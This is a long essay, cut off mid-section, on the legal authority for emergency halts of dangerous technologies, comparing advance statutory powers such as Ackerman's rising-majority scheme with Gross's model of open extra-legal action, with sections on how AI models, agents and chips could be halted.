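# Emergency Halts of Dangerous Technologies: Legal Powers Prepared in Advance and Action Outside the Law

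## What an emergency halt is and what can authorise one

An emergency halt is an order or decision that immediately stops the use, sale or development of a technology, before anyone has finished a full inquiry into the danger. Aviation authorities do this when they ground an aircraft type, and since 2026 the US government has done something similar to artificial intelligence. A halt is useful because it is fast, but its speed conflicts with ordinary procedure, in which an authority gathers evidence, hears the people affected and gives reasons before it takes away their business. Lawyers and political theorists disagree about where the authority for a halt should come from and whether it has to come from law.

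An emergency halt interrupts something that is already running or about to start, on evidence that may turn out to be wrong. A legislature or agency adopts a ban after deliberation and means to keep it, while refusing a licence keeps a product off the market in the first place. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) objects to the popular phrase "kill switch" because it reduces a halt to a device. He argues that a working stop depends on what people can physically interrupt, who may order the interruption, what evidence justifies it, and whose knowledge counts in judging that evidence.

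The difference between being able to stop a machine and being entitled to stop it matters in practice. Perez had two language models from rival companies classify some 1,400 reported cases of harm involving AI. In about 80% of the 1,213 cases where the AI system was central to the harm, nothing stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but did not happen, the main thing missing was legal authority for harms such as fraud and deepfakes, and technical capacity for vehicles, robots and other systems that act physically or on their own. This breakdown is less reliable than the overall figure, because the two models agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80% of cases but on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60%.

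### What a halt can reach

The narrowest halt applies to a single unit, such as one chemical plant with a faulty valve. The evidence and the order then concern the same plant, and few people outside it notice the halt.

Halting a whole class of products requires inferring from the units that failed that the others like them are also dangerous. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the Boeing 787 after two incidents with its lithium-ion batteries, because every 787 carried the same kind of battery. By contrast, in 2010 a federal judge blocked the six-month suspension of deepwater drilling that the Department of the Interior had imposed after the Deepwater Horizon blowout, partly because the department had assumed that every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. Rigs with different owners, equipment and crews may not share a design the way aircraft of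 one type do.

A halt can also apply only to further development, so that work on the next version stops while existing products stay in use. This suits cases where the danger comes from future versions of a technology, but it does not address dangers from products already on the market.

Finally, an authority can target the infrastructure on which a technology runs. In 2010 and 2011, American courts authorised the takedown of the servers behind two botnets, networks of computers that criminals had hijacked and were controlling remotely. One order can reach activity spread over thousands of machines, but the infrastructure often has other, innocent users.

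A halt that begins at once may still need to be gradual. A refinery holds material under heat and pressure, and a sudden loss of power can cause the release that the halt was meant to prevent. American workplace-safety law therefore allows even a court-ordered shutdown to proceed "in a safe and orderly manner".

### Four sources of authority

An official who wants to halt a technology has four ways to go about it.

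A *prepared halt power* is authority that a law grants in advance, with stated conditions and limits. The FAA used one in 2019 to ground the Boeing 737 MAX.

A *stretched power* is a statute written for another purpose that an official uses to order a halt. For example, in June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two AI models made by Anthropic, which then withdrew both models for everyone.

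An *informal halt* follows a request or pressure, without a binding order. In the same month, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, delayed the release of its model GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

An *extra-legal measure* is an act that an official knows to be unlawful, carries out for public safety and openly admits. The official then hopes for *ratification*, meaning approval after the fact by a legislature, court, jury or the voters. The usual example is Abraham Lincoln, who enlarged the army without the consent of Congress in the first months of the American Civil War, then reported what he had done and trusted Congress to approve it. *Chaos and Rules* (Gross, 2003) illustrates the dilemma with Lincoln's question, in his message of July 1861, of whether "all the laws but one" should go unexecuted to keep that one from being broken. The example is imperfect because Lincoln also argued that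 he had broken no law.

The boundaries between these categories are blurry. A polite request is partly coercive when the agency making it could also revoke the firm's licence. Stretched powers and extra-legal measures can look identical from outside, because a court may later find that the stretched statute never covered the case. They differ in how the official justifies the act. Someone who stretches a statute insists that the law allowed it, while someone who takes an extra-legal measure concedes that it did not and asks for forgiveness or approval.

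### A stop order is not a state of emergency

Most theory about emergencies concerns a much larger event than the grounding of an aircraft. In *Respect for Democracy, Human Rights and the Rule of Law*, Alivizatos, Bílková and colleagues (2020) write as members of the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law. They define a state of emergency as a temporary situation in which the executive receives exceptional powers and exceptional rules apply, to overcome a fundamental threat to a country. They add that the powers in normal legislation must be insufficient.

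A regulator's stop order does not require that precondition, because it is issued under normal legislation. When the FAA grounds an aircraft, it binds airlines and their pilots under a statute that is always in force. Passengers may have flights cancelled but keep all their rights. Congress continues to legislate, and the manufacturer can still go to court.

A state of emergency changes the rules for everybody. The executive typically makes law by decree in place of the legislature, and it may impose curfews, prohibit gatherings or detain people without the usual safeguards. Governments may also derogate from human rights treaties, which means temporarily suspending some of their obligations. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights allows this only in an officially proclaimed public emergency that "threatens the life of the nation". An International Law Association committee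 that reviewed three decades of state practice stresses that these measures interfere with the rights of large numbers of people whether or not the measures are lawful.

Some cases are hard to classify. The committee lists technological disasters, along with wars, coups and terrorism, among the occasions on which states have declared emergencies, so a single accident can produce both kinds of measure. A nuclear regulator might close a reactor under its licence while the government declares an emergency to clear the surrounding district. Some governments use exceptional powers without declaring an emergency, which lawyers call a de facto emergency. Alivizatos and colleagues also describe a spectrum, with governments having less need to declare an emergency where ordinary public-health statutes already permit drastic quarantines, but they warn against weakening the distinction. Whether a government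 has declared an emergency is therefore a poor test on its own, and it is better to ask who loses which protections and under what law.

### The legal steps

A prepared halt power begins with *delegation*, in which a legislature passes a statute that lets an agency or minister give a certain kind of order. These powers vary in strength. Under American workplace-safety law, an inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot close the plant, and the Secretary of Labor has to ask a court to do it. The Clean Air Act lets the environmental regulator issue its own order when there is no time for a lawsuit. European law on major industrial accidents goes further by requiring national authorities to ban a site from operating if its safety measures are seriously deficient.

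The statute normally names a *trigger*, the fact or finding that must exist before the official may act. An order is unlawful if its trigger is missing or if it goes beyond the wording of the statute, and orders made under stretched powers always carry this risk.

In *judicial review*, a court checks whether the official had the power, followed the required procedure and gave adequate reasons. Perez points out that agency stop orders take effect without a judge's prior approval and that courts examine them only afterwards, so a company must obey the order before a court hears its challenge.

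Because a full case can take months or years, the company may ask the court for a *stay*, which suspends the agency's order while the court considers it, or a *preliminary injunction*, which forbids officials to enforce the order in the meantime. To obtain an injunction in a US federal court, the challenger must show that it will probably win, that it will probably suffer harm that no later payment could repair, and that fairness and the public interest favour an injunction. The Supreme Court held in 2008 that a mere possibility of such harm is not enough. The test for a stay is much the same. A win at this stage can be narrow. In the drilling companies' 2010 case, the Interior Department withdrew the suspension that the judge had blocked and issued another to the same effect, and an appeals court later held that the injunction had covered only the original.

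A statute or order may end a halt through an *expiry clause*, a *restart condition*, or both. An expiry clause ends the order on a fixed date unless someone renews it, so the regulator must act to keep the halt in place. An order under the Clean Air Act's emergency provision, for example, lasts at most sixty days. A restart condition sets out what the operator must show before the technology may run again, which puts the burden on the company. The 787 order had no end date, but airlines could fly the aircraft once they had modified the battery system by an approved method, even if investigators had not yet explained the original failures.

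*Compensation* is payment for losses that a halt causes. It matters more for emergency halts than for ordinary regulation, because an official who acts before an inquiry will sometimes stop something harmless. Even a short halt can cause lasting losses. After the 2010 drilling suspension, rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

### What there is to switch off in an AI system

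An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot is a very large file of numbers called *weights*. A developer produces them by *training*, a long computation on thousands of specialised chips, and then adjusts them in a shorter stage called *post-training*. Running the finished model to get an answer is called *inference*. The weights of most *frontier models*, the most capable at a given time, never leave the data centres that the developer owns or rents. A user's request travels over the internet to a data centre, where chips run the model and send back the answer.

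The simplest way to halt an AI model is to cut off access to it. The developer can close an account, or stop serving the model to everybody, without changing or deleting the weights.

Many AI systems are now *agents*, in which a model is connected to a program that carries out what the model proposes, such as sending an email or moving money. Perez explains that the model only produces a request, which the program must then act on using its passwords and digital keys. Anyone who controls those keys can revoke them, and the agent can then no longer act, whatever the model produces next. Revoking them does not undo emails already sent or cancel tasks already scheduled elsewhere.

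A cloud company or a government can also target the chips. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, distinguish the capacity to restrict training from the capacities to restrict post-training and inference, because they address different dangers. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, halting training is too late for that model, and only restricting inference or post-training helps. They rate controls for whole data centres as ready to use, and controls built into the chips as lacking even working prototypes.

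A halt is hard to enforce once a model's weights have been copied. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and thieves may take others. Whoever holds a copy can run it on their own hardware, so an order to the original developer doesn't stop them. Barnett and colleagues therefore emphasise preventing release and theft, since control afterwards may be impossible. Deletion is also hard to verify, because weights can be copied quickly and copying leaves the original intact. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered the photo-app company Everalbum to destroy face-recognition models it had developed from its users' images. The company had to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement, which an outsider could not easily check.

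### Four positions

The theorists whose ideas dominate this subject wrote mostly about terrorism, war and financial collapse, and Gross expressly limits his article to violent crises.

Ackerman (2004) argues in *The Emergency Constitution* that a constitutional democracy should design its emergency powers in advance, with political checks that allow their brief use and stop them from becoming permanent.

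Gross holds that officials may sometimes have to act outside the law, provided they say so publicly and leave it to the people to punish or ratify what they did.

In *The Constitution of Law*, Dyzenhaus argues that law can still govern an emergency if judges, the legislature and the executive all help uphold its principles. In his view, a statute that merely permits the executive to act does not amount to the rule of law.

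In *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State*, Posner and Vermeule draw on the German jurist Carl Schmitt to argue that politics determines how governments act in a crisis far more than legal constraint does.

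## The case for procedures written in advance

Ackerman belongs to a long line of writers who think a free state should settle its emergency powers before it needs them. The classic statement comes from Niccolò Machiavelli, the Florentine official and political writer, who discussed the Roman dictatorship in his *Discourses on Livy* in the 1510s. A Roman dictator was a temporary magistrate with nearly unlimited power to deal with one crisis. Critics blamed the office for the later tyranny, since Caesar had ruled under that title. In *The Dictatorial Authority Did Good, and Not Harm, to the Roman Republic*, Machiavelli answers that Rome lost its freedom to men who had held command for too long, and that they would have found another title if this one had not existed.

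Machiavelli's argument for the office begins with the need for speed. No council or magistrate in a republic can do much alone, and getting several people to agree takes time, so ordinary procedure is dangerous when a problem is urgent. A republic with no alternative must either keep to its procedures and be ruined, or break them to survive. Machiavelli thinks that breaking them is harmful even when it works, because people get used to seeing officials break the law for good ends, and someone later uses the same excuse for bad ones. He concludes that a republic should have "a remedy for every accident" in its laws.

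An official who halts a technology without authority may leave an example for a successor to cite, even if the official meant well, was right about the danger and prevented a disaster. American history offers some support for this argument. During the Civil War Lincoln suspended habeas corpus, the right to have a judge review one's detention. He dismissed the fear of lasting damage by saying that no sick man acquires a permanent taste for emetics. Michael Ignatieff traces what happened next in *The Ethics of Emergency*, from the Gifford Lectures. The right did return after the war, and in 1866 the Supreme Court condemned the idea that a crisis can suspend parts of the Constitution. But in 1942 the government cited Lincoln's military commissions to justify trying German saboteurs before one of its own, and the Bush administration drew on the same precedent after 2001. Gross shares this worry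 about precedent, which is why he prefers openly breaking the law to stretching it.

### A temporary office with fixed limits

The Romans separated the power to declare a crisis from the power to deal with it. According to Ackerman, the Senate proposed a dictatorship to the two consuls, the chief magistrates, who held office for a year. The consuls then appointed the dictator together or drew lots to decide which of them would do it, and neither could appoint himself. Machiavelli thought the Romans gave the consuls this choice to spare their pride, because a wound hurts less when it is self-inflicted. Ackerman sees a more useful effect, which is that the consuls had a strong reason not to appoint a dictator without real need, since they would have to take orders from him.

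A Roman dictator served a term of at most six months that could not be renewed. He could act only against the danger for which the consuls had appointed him. Within that task he decided alone and punished without appeal, but he could not take authority from the Senate or the people or change the city's institutions. He depended on the Senate for money and had no power to start an offensive war. Ackerman counts about ninety dictators in some three hundred years, none of whom stayed past his term.

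The original Roman dictatorship had a good record, but Machiavelli says this depended on the citizens being uncorrupted. In such a republic, he argues, nobody could gather the wealth and followers needed to abuse the office, and a man who had them would frighten the voters. The rules failed once the citizens became corrupt. Sulla and Caesar took the title of dictator long after the original office had fallen out of use, and neither kept to the six-month limit.

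Roman law fixed who appointed a dictator, for how long and for what task, but let the dictator choose the remedy. A legislature can therefore meet Machiavelli's demand for a remedy for every accident by naming a decision-maker and setting limits, without foreseeing each accident.

Clinton Rossiter, an American political scientist, tried to turn such experience into general rules in *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948), a study of emergency government in Rome, Germany, France, Britain and the United States. He set eleven conditions, three of which govern the start. The emergency regime must be necessary to preserve the state and its constitution, the people who will hold the power must not decide to create it, and the government must provide at the outset for the regime to end. While it lasts, officials must act under legal authority, change no right or procedure more than the crisis requires,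 and adopt nothing permanent. They must also represent every part of the public that wants to defend the constitution, and answer for everything they do. Someone other than the holder of the power must decide when to end the regime, it must not outlast the crisis, and the government must then return as nearly as possible to its earlier form.

Only some of Rossiter's rules suit a regulator's halt. An aviation authority both finds the danger and issues the order, which breaks the rule about who decides. Fully returning to earlier conditions is often the wrong aim for a technology. Airlines, for example, could fly their 787s again only after changing the battery system. Rossiter also leaves open what would happen if officials didn't follow the rules.

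### Ackerman's rising majorities

Ackerman tries to fill that gap with votes. He wrote after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and was mainly concerned with the power to detain suspects without the evidence that criminal law requires. He fears that politicians will answer each attack with repressive laws that then stay in force. He puts little trust in written standards alone, because a president can always find clever lawyers to stretch their meaning.

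His scheme allows emergency powers only after an actual attack that kills many people and threatens more of the same. Security services always report serious threats, and they do so in secret, so a government that could act on warnings could act whenever it liked. The executive may use the powers alone for a week if the legislature is sitting, and for at most two weeks if it is not. The emergency then lapses unless a majority votes to continue it for two or three months. Extending it for another two months requires 60% of the votes, the two months after that require 70%, and every later extension requires 80%.

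Suppose the executive of a country with a hundred-seat legislature declares an emergency on 1 March, and the first approval lasts two months. The first and last results in the table are from Ackerman, and the middle two are illustrative.

| Vote held | Votes needed | Result | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 March | 51 | 99 to 1 | continues to 8 May |
| 8 May | 60 | 91 to 9 | continues to 8 July |
| 8 July | 70 | 84 to 16 | continues to 8 September |
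| 8 September | 80 | 79 to 21 | ends |

The emergency has lasted a little over six months, about as long as a Roman dictatorship, and it ends even though nearly four-fifths of the legislators want to keep it. Under a simple-majority rule they could have renewed it indefinitely, as Israel's parliament can with the emergency in force since the state's foundation. Ackerman also expects the executive to use its powers mildly from the beginning, because it will soon need opposition support in the later votes. A legislator who has already voted for the emergency and two renewals can oppose the next one without looking weak on terrorism.

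After an emergency lapses, the threshold for declaring a new one falls in steps, from 80% at first to 70% two months later, and so on. Declaring an emergency after a second attack within weeks would therefore require almost everybody's agreement, which Ackerman evidently thinks the attack would produce.

None of this works if legislators vote without information, so he gives opposition parties a majority on the committees that oversee the emergency. Those parties would nominate three candidates for chair, and the governing party would pick one. The committees would see all documents immediately and report to the legislature before each renewal. After the emergency, a further inquiry, again with an opposition majority, would publish its findings within a year.

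South Africa's constitution has a simpler version. A simple majority can approve an emergency for up to 21 days and then extend it for up to three months, after which each extension needs 60%. Ackerman calls this a breakthrough but sees a weakness, since the African National Congress won 266 of the 400 seats in 1999, enough to renew an emergency indefinitely on its own. Poland's rules are too rigid instead. The president can declare an emergency for ninety days and the lower house can extend it once, for sixty, after which it must end even if the crisis continues. Ackerman thinks officials are tempted to break the law when it doesn't fit the circumstances, which is the dilemma Machiavelli described.

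Rising thresholds are hard to apply to machines. Detention gets worse for the innocent with every month, so it makes sense to let a minority end it. But if 21 of 100 legislators can end a reactor's halt, the reactor can restart even though the other 79 believe it is dangerous. A restart condition works better there, because the decision then depends on the operator's evidence. Ackerman treats epidemics and natural disasters separately. The laws for these let officials seize property and impose quarantines, and he accepts fast technical decisions followed by justice for the owners, since nobody is likely to treat the owners as political enemies. Most halts resemble these cases, but the short period of unilateral action and the rule that a second body must then agree still carry over from detention.

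### Replies to Ackerman

The constitutional lawyers Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, think Ackerman's whole plan is impractical. Their first objection is that nobody can tell what powers a declaration of emergency would release. Ackerman often writes as though detention were the main one, but elsewhere suggests an open-ended range of measures, without saying whether Congress would define them in advance, Congress would define them when the emergency came, or the executive would define them. His best answer is that he rules out some measures, including censorship and changes to the basic laws on the legislature, courts and executive. But a list of exclusions doesn't define the powers that remain, so the objection is still a warning to anyone who drafts a halt power. If a statute authorises "a halt" of an AI system without saying whether the order can cover new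 training, access to existing models or a cloud company's chips, an official will have to make the hardest choices under time pressure.

Their deeper objection is a dilemma. If Ackerman's scheme permits only what the Constitution already permits, it adds nothing. If it permits more, it sets aside a connected system of law that judges and others have worked out through long conflict. Tribe and Gudridge doubt that this law is so useless in a crisis that the country should put it away. Ackerman would reply by pointing to *Korematsu*, the 1944 decision in which the Supreme Court upheld the wartime exclusion of Japanese Americans from designated areas. Ordinary constitutional law was fully in force, and it failed. Congress did not compensate the former internees until 1988, with $20,000 each. Such slow repentance may be tolerable if a country has one great crisis in a lifetime, but Ackerman expected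 attacks to come more often.

The arguments over detention are closely balanced, but the dilemma is easy to resolve for halts, because a legislature can give an agency a new power without suspending anyone's constitutional rights. The Clean Air Act's sixty-day orders already work this way.

Tribe and Gudridge also object to what they call amnesia in Ackerman's plan to keep emergency measures from setting precedents for normal times. They argue that a legal system improves partly by remembering its wrongs and the reasons people gave for them. Ackerman's public inquiry partly answers this objection by preserving the facts, but a committee's report does not bind anyone as a judgment would. Courts do build up such a memory when they review stop orders in the ordinary way, as the 2010 drilling case shows.

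Another critic, in The New York Review of Books, points out that the plan would not stop officials from using their other legal powers. Likewise, an official who finds a halt statute's conditions inconvenient can still stretch another power to order a halt, unless the legislature makes the statute the only legal way to order one.

Vermeule (2006) argues in *Self-Defeating Proposals* that a proposal defeats itself when its author ascribes to people motives, beliefs or political opportunities that are incompatible with the solution. He finds this fault in the book Ackerman developed from his essay. The politicians in the essay exploit panic, compete to be more repressive and use lawyers to get round inconvenient texts. It is hard to see why such people would enact a law that lets a fifth of the legislature overrule them, or obey it once they were frightened.

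One reason to write procedures in advance is that the same people behave differently at different times. Ignatieff recalls the comparison with Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew he would not resist the Sirens when he heard them. Legislators who do not know who will govern during the next emergency also have reason to limit whoever does. South Africans wrote their 60% rule after suffering under the emergency decrees of the apartheid years, and Canada's Parliament passed an Emergencies Act with separate rules for different kinds of crisis. According to Lawfare, Canadian courts have since treated that Act's definitions as binding limits on the cabinet and required an objective basis for declaring an emergency.

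The plan also takes less courage than Vermeule's charge suggests. In a House of Representatives with 435 members, 88 votes are enough to defeat a renewal that requires 80%. A blocking minority can exist even when the majority is frightened. Ackerman cites an American Civil Liberties Union scorecard for the Congress that passed the Patriot Act, the main counterterrorism law of 2001, by overwhelming margins. In that Congress, 115 members took the organisation's side on at least 80% of the fifteen issues scored.

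Vermeule's point still applies to Ackerman's fallback for the United States, where he concedes that a constitutional amendment is out of reach and proposes an ordinary statute. Congress can repeal a statute by ordinary majority with the president's signature, so a panicked majority could remove the 80% rule. A constitutional rule like South Africa's is better protected. With technology, the difficulty probably comes earlier, when the power is created. Panic after an accident favours a halt, so few politicians would want to repeal the power then. But the power has to be written in quiet years, when the industry has strong reasons to oppose it and most voters have little reason to care.

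### Why emergency workers follow scripts

A second argument for preparing rules in advance, besides restraining officials, is that they make the response itself better. Holmes (2009) opens *In Case of Emergency* with his daughter, who lay in a coma after a fall and needed blood. Two nurses hurried in. One read the blood type aloud from the bag and the other read it from the chart, then they swapped and did it again. They knew that delay could kill her, but they took the time to follow the script because people under pressure make mistakes that a second reading catches.

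Holmes, a political theorist at New York University's law school, argues that rules help people act under pressure. He was answering the Bush administration's defenders, who held that speed requires freedom from rules. He thinks people under pressure freeze, fixate on one danger and miss another, and are slow to admit errors. A rule made in calm conditions corrects for this, saves the time needed to decide, and lets several people act together without discussion. A team can also rehearse a rule, but not a leader's discretion. Holmes adds that rules leave room for improvisation. Nurses who check blood types mechanically can still invent a treatment for an unusual patient, and they do it better because they don't have to think about the blood type.

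Holmes does not claim that every rule helps. In one of his examples, a five-step checklist in Michigan intensive care units cut bloodstream infections by two-thirds within three months. A federal office then prohibited the checklist because it infringed the consent rights of patients and staff. A badly conceived rule had blocked a good one, and critics of rules in an emergency could cite the episode as easily as he does.

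Elaine Scarry, a Harvard scholar, makes a parallel case in her book *Thinking in an Emergency*. She argues that governments claiming an emergency wrongly assume that people must stop thinking in order to act. In remarks that The Rumpus printed in *Emergency Thinking* (2011), she calls thinking and emergency action "deeply compatible" and attributes this to habit. Hadfield (2011), in a review with the same title as the book, explains that Scarry sees a practised habit as a form of thought, and laws and protocols as habits that people deliberate on before they need them.

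*Thinking in an Emergency, by Elaine Scarry* (Frykholm 2012) describes Scarry's four models of emergency preparation. The first is cardiopulmonary resuscitation, which shows the value of training many people, since a trained person is then more likely to be nearby. The second is mutual aid contracts, in which communities agree beforehand who will do what in a fire or flood, and accept limits on some freedoms for very short periods. The third is Switzerland, which has built fallout shelters for all its inhabitants and rehearses their use. The fourth is the American Constitution's requirement that Congress take part in a decision to go to war, which Scarry thinks presidents have undermined since the invention of nuclear weapons.

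Resuscitation training makes a rescuer act faster, while the war clauses are meant to slow a president down. That difference matters for halts, because a halt stops something dangerous and delay usually makes the danger worse. Scarry's examples together suggest making protective acts quick and dangerous acts slow. A halt is often protective, but a mistaken one can shut down a hospital's computer systems or a country's air traffic, so an official cannot assume that a halt is protective.

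### Whether a new technology gives anyone the practice

Holmes acknowledges the objection that trauma teams face recurring problems, and that questions such as a patient's blood type have only one right answer, while defenders of executive discretion say an unprecedented threat is different. He replies that people facing a new threat are still predictably prone to panic and fixation. He also separates urgency from novelty. For urgent and familiar dangers, he recommends "first-order rules", which tell people what to do, such as "always wash your hands". For new dangers that last for years, he recommends "second-order rules" about how to decide, such as getting a second opinion before major surgery. He considers nuclear terrorism a lasting danger, so officials have time to consult.

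This leaves out dangers that are both urgent and new, as the first serious failure of a technology can be. In a hospital, situations recur, so nurses can recognise them and the profession can find out whether its rule works. The Michigan units could count infections before and after the checklist. Nobody can make that comparison for a protocol to halt a technology that has failed only once.

How much this weakens the case depends on what has to be familiar. The Boeing 787's batteries were unusual for an airliner, but any aviation official could recognise a battery failure as dangerous without knowing its cause. Much of the harm people already do with AI, such as fraud, is also familiar, and a first-order rule could cover it now.

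Frontier models pose a harder problem, because the reason to halt one may be a test result that suggests a dangerous ability before anybody has used it. Ackerman's requirement of an actual attack would rule out a halt at that stage, and a halt may come too late once copies of the weights have spread. He set that requirement because outsiders cannot check a secret warning. This objection is much weaker if independent testers can repeat a result, and a legislature could accept such a result as a trigger. The objection still applies in full to a result that only the developer or a security agency has seen.

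People can practise responding even to an unfamiliar danger. Airline crews drill for a sudden loss of cabin pressure that most of them will never experience. A developer can rehearse closing off access to a model and revoking an agent's keys, and a refinery can rehearse an orderly shutdown, without knowing what will make these steps necessary. Holmes's first-order rules suit the steps themselves but not the decision about when to take them, which is better suited to the Roman approach of giving a named person a defined task for a short term.

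The medical analogy also understates the harm of a mistake. Reading a blood type twice takes a few seconds and harms nobody if the bag was right, but a mistaken halt can strand passengers or, as after the 2010 drilling suspension, drive equipment out of a region. A rule that requires a halt whenever some event occurs therefore needs better evidence than a rule that requires a second look, and that evidence is weakest for new technologies. Although Ackerman did not make this argument, his one-week limit on acting alone is useful here because it caps the damage from a wrong first judgment and gives the second body a few more days of information than the first official had.

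## The case for breaking the law openly and answering for it afterwards

However carefully a legislature prepares, some official will eventually face a danger that no statute covers. The English philosopher John Locke, in his *Second Treatise of Government* (about 1689), thought a ruler should be free to pull down an innocent man's house to stop a fire from spreading, even though the law protects the man's property. He called this power *prerogative*, meaning the discretion to act for the public good without the backing of the law and sometimes against it. A legislature cannot foresee everything, he argued, and may be too slow to deal with a sudden danger.

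Locke judged each use of prerogative by its purpose. A ruler who used it for the public good acted rightly, and the people had tacitly consented to this in advance. If he used it for his own benefit, no judge on earth could hear the complaint, and the people's only remedy was to revolt. People seldom revolt over a single mistake, such as the wrongful demolition of one house, so Locke's account leaves rulers unaccountable for most of their mistakes.

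Most of the American founders accepted some version of this doctrine. In *Thomas Jefferson to John B. Colvin* (1810), Jefferson argued that a high official sometimes has a duty to go beyond the law, because a country destroyed by strict obedience to its laws loses the laws too. The question arose because General James Wilkinson had arrested supposed members of a conspiracy led by Aaron Burr, a former vice-president, in New Orleans and sent them to the capital, although the law entitled them to a trial in the territory. Wilkinson was expecting a British fleet that never came, and Jefferson insisted that the public should judge him on the information he had at the time. Jefferson had been president during the affair, so he was also defending his own administration.

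Jefferson held that an official with petty duties may not break the law, and that nobody may do so when there is time for a legal course. He illustrated the second limit with an imaginary case in which a president could buy the Floridas cheaply, but Congress had not voted the money and would not meet for three weeks. If the offer would probably last that long, the president should wait. If an opponent in Congress was certain to drag out the debate until the seller changed his mind, the president should buy and trust the country to forgive him. The official must decide which case he is in "at his own peril".

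Locke's fire and several of Jefferson's examples concern property. Jefferson mentions a private house that Washington shelled because it was troubling his army, and food that a starving crew takes from another ship. Closing a dangerous factory is more like these cases than like torture, the case Gross chose.

### Gross's model, step by step

Gross turned this tradition into a procedure, which he calls the Extra-Legal Measures model. In his test case, the police hold a suspect who has planted a bomb in a crowded shopping mall and are certain that only torture will make her reveal where it is. Gross expects them to torture her whatever the law says. Afterwards they will probably deny it or claim that necessity made it legal, unless they have already persuaded a judge to issue a warrant. He thinks all three are bad for the law.

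In his model the ban on torture stays absolute and nobody can license an exception. An official who believes that only breaking the ban will avert a catastrophe must decide for herself whether to do so. If she breaks it, she must tell the public what she did, admit that it was unlawful and give her reasons. The public then decides, directly or through its representatives, whether to ratify the act. If it refuses, she may have to resign, pay damages or stand trial. She runs the same risks if the public never decides, because only explicit approval protects her.

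Gross thinks Locke failed to separate two questions. The official has to judge at once what will prevent the disaster, which is a practical question. The public judges later whether the act was wrong, and may condemn it even if it worked. Gross builds on the philosopher Michael Walzer, who argued that a politician may have to dirty her hands to protect people, and that a moral politician admits having done so.

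Gross's best historical example is Captain George Little. During hostilities with France, Congress let the president order the seizure of ships sailing to French ports. President Adams told his captains to seize ships sailing from them as well, and Little captured a Danish vessel coming from France. In 1804 the Supreme Court held that the president's order could not legalise the seizure and that Little owed damages. Congress repaid him in 1807. The case illustrates the last steps of Gross's procedure, in which a court enforces the law and the legislature can then relieve an official who acted in good faith. It is a weaker example of the first step, because Little was following orders and did not knowingly break the law.

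### Why doubt should restrain an official

The official cannot be sure when she acts that the public will approve, and Gross relies on this doubt to restrain her. An official who uses a lawful emergency power risks little, while one who breaks the law risks her career, her savings and perhaps her liberty. She should therefore break the law only if preventing the harm matters more to her than the penalty, allowing for the chance that she escapes it. Gross adds that approval is less certain when the violated right is more important. He also expects people to choose more carefully when they must later defend their acts in public.

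The prospect of punishment afterwards may restrain the wrong people. The danger threatens the public but the official bears the penalty, so a timid official may do nothing when she ought to act, while a bold one may see little risk of a penalty. Since the 1971 case of *Bivens*, people have been able to sue some federal officials personally for violating their constitutional rights, but Gross accepts that the government now pays the resulting judgments almost automatically. He defends the basic logic of the arrangement, but his argument depends on what officials expect to happen to them, and an official who expects the government to pay has much less reason to hesitate.

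### How emergency law spreads

Gross's other main argument is that lawful emergency powers spread beyond the emergency. In 1988 the British government limited the right to silence in Northern Ireland, citing terrorists who refused to answer questions, but the order applied to every suspect there. Six years later Parliament adopted almost the same wording for England and Wales. Opponents found the measure hard to fight because many of them had not objected when it affected only Northern Ireland.

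Israeli governments used their power to make emergency regulations fairly sparingly until the early 1970s, mostly for security. From 1974 they used it almost routinely in labour disputes and monetary matters. Gross cites a scholar who found that compulsory work orders had a "narcotic effect" on officials, who no longer had to put up with slow negotiations. Measures that once seemed extreme also become the starting point for the next crisis.

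People accept emergency powers because they expect some boundary to limit them. In a comment for Boston Review, Gross lists four boundaries: between crisis and normal times, between one territory and another, between foreign and domestic affairs, and between "us" and "them". He argues that none of them holds. By the mid-1970s, for example, the United States had four declared emergencies in force, the oldest more than forty years old.

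These examples show that lawful powers spread, but not that unlawful acts spread less. Machiavelli feared that unlawful acts also spread, by example. Gross replies that a breach everybody recognises as a breach stays on the record as an exception, whereas officials can cite a lawful act as authority for the next one. Lincoln's legacy gives this argument some support. Gross observes that, on the most influential reading of Lincoln's conduct, the Constitution gave him emergency powers. Later presidents have claimed such powers for themselves rather than presenting themselves as lawbreakers in need of forgiveness.

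Justice Robert Jackson acknowledged in his dissent in *Korematsu* that wartime commanders will do what they expect to succeed, and that the Constitution cannot always confine them. But he wrote that a military order is unlikely to outlast the emergency, while a judgment declaring it constitutional sets a precedent, a principle that "lies about like a loaded weapon" for any later authority with a plausible claim of urgent need. Similarly, if a court approved stretching a statutory power to halt one technology, officials could rely on the same reading of the statute to halt the next.

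Dyzenhaus notes a weakness in Jackson's position. Jackson agreed with the majority that judges cannot intelligently assess military decisions, but another dissenter, Justice Frank Murphy, assessed this one and found that the army had no reasonable basis for it. Judges can therefore ask for the evidence behind an emergency measure instead of only approving it or leaving it alone. They are usually better placed to weigh that evidence when an aircraft is grounded or a plant is closed than they are in wartime.

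### Indemnity acts

Legislatures forgave officials long before Gross proposed a model for it. An *indemnity act* is a statute that protects officials from lawsuits or prosecution for what they have already done. Congress ratified Lincoln's military measures in August 1861 and passed a broader immunity law in 1863. The Supreme Court upheld that law in 1884 and remarked that all governments pass such acts when the occasion requires.

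A. V. Dicey, the Victorian authority on the English constitution, called indemnity "the legalisation of illegality". He saw it as evidence that the law had stayed supreme, since nobody needs an indemnity for a lawful act. Dyzenhaus, in *The Puzzle of Martial Law* (2009), accepts the logic but says it makes Dicey's claim look rather hollow. The legislature chooses the terms, and some indemnity acts have covered everything the executive did.

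His main example is Jamaica, where a protest at Morant Bay turned violent in October 1865 and the protesters killed eighteen people. Governor Edward Eyre proclaimed martial law and kept it in force for a month, although the rising was effectively over within days. His forces killed 439 black Jamaicans, flogged 600 and destroyed about a thousand homes. The colony's legislature, which was dominated by landowners and mostly represented the people Eyre had been protecting, passed an indemnity act. In 1870 an English court held that the act barred a Jamaican's lawsuit against him.

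### Whether the public would refuse

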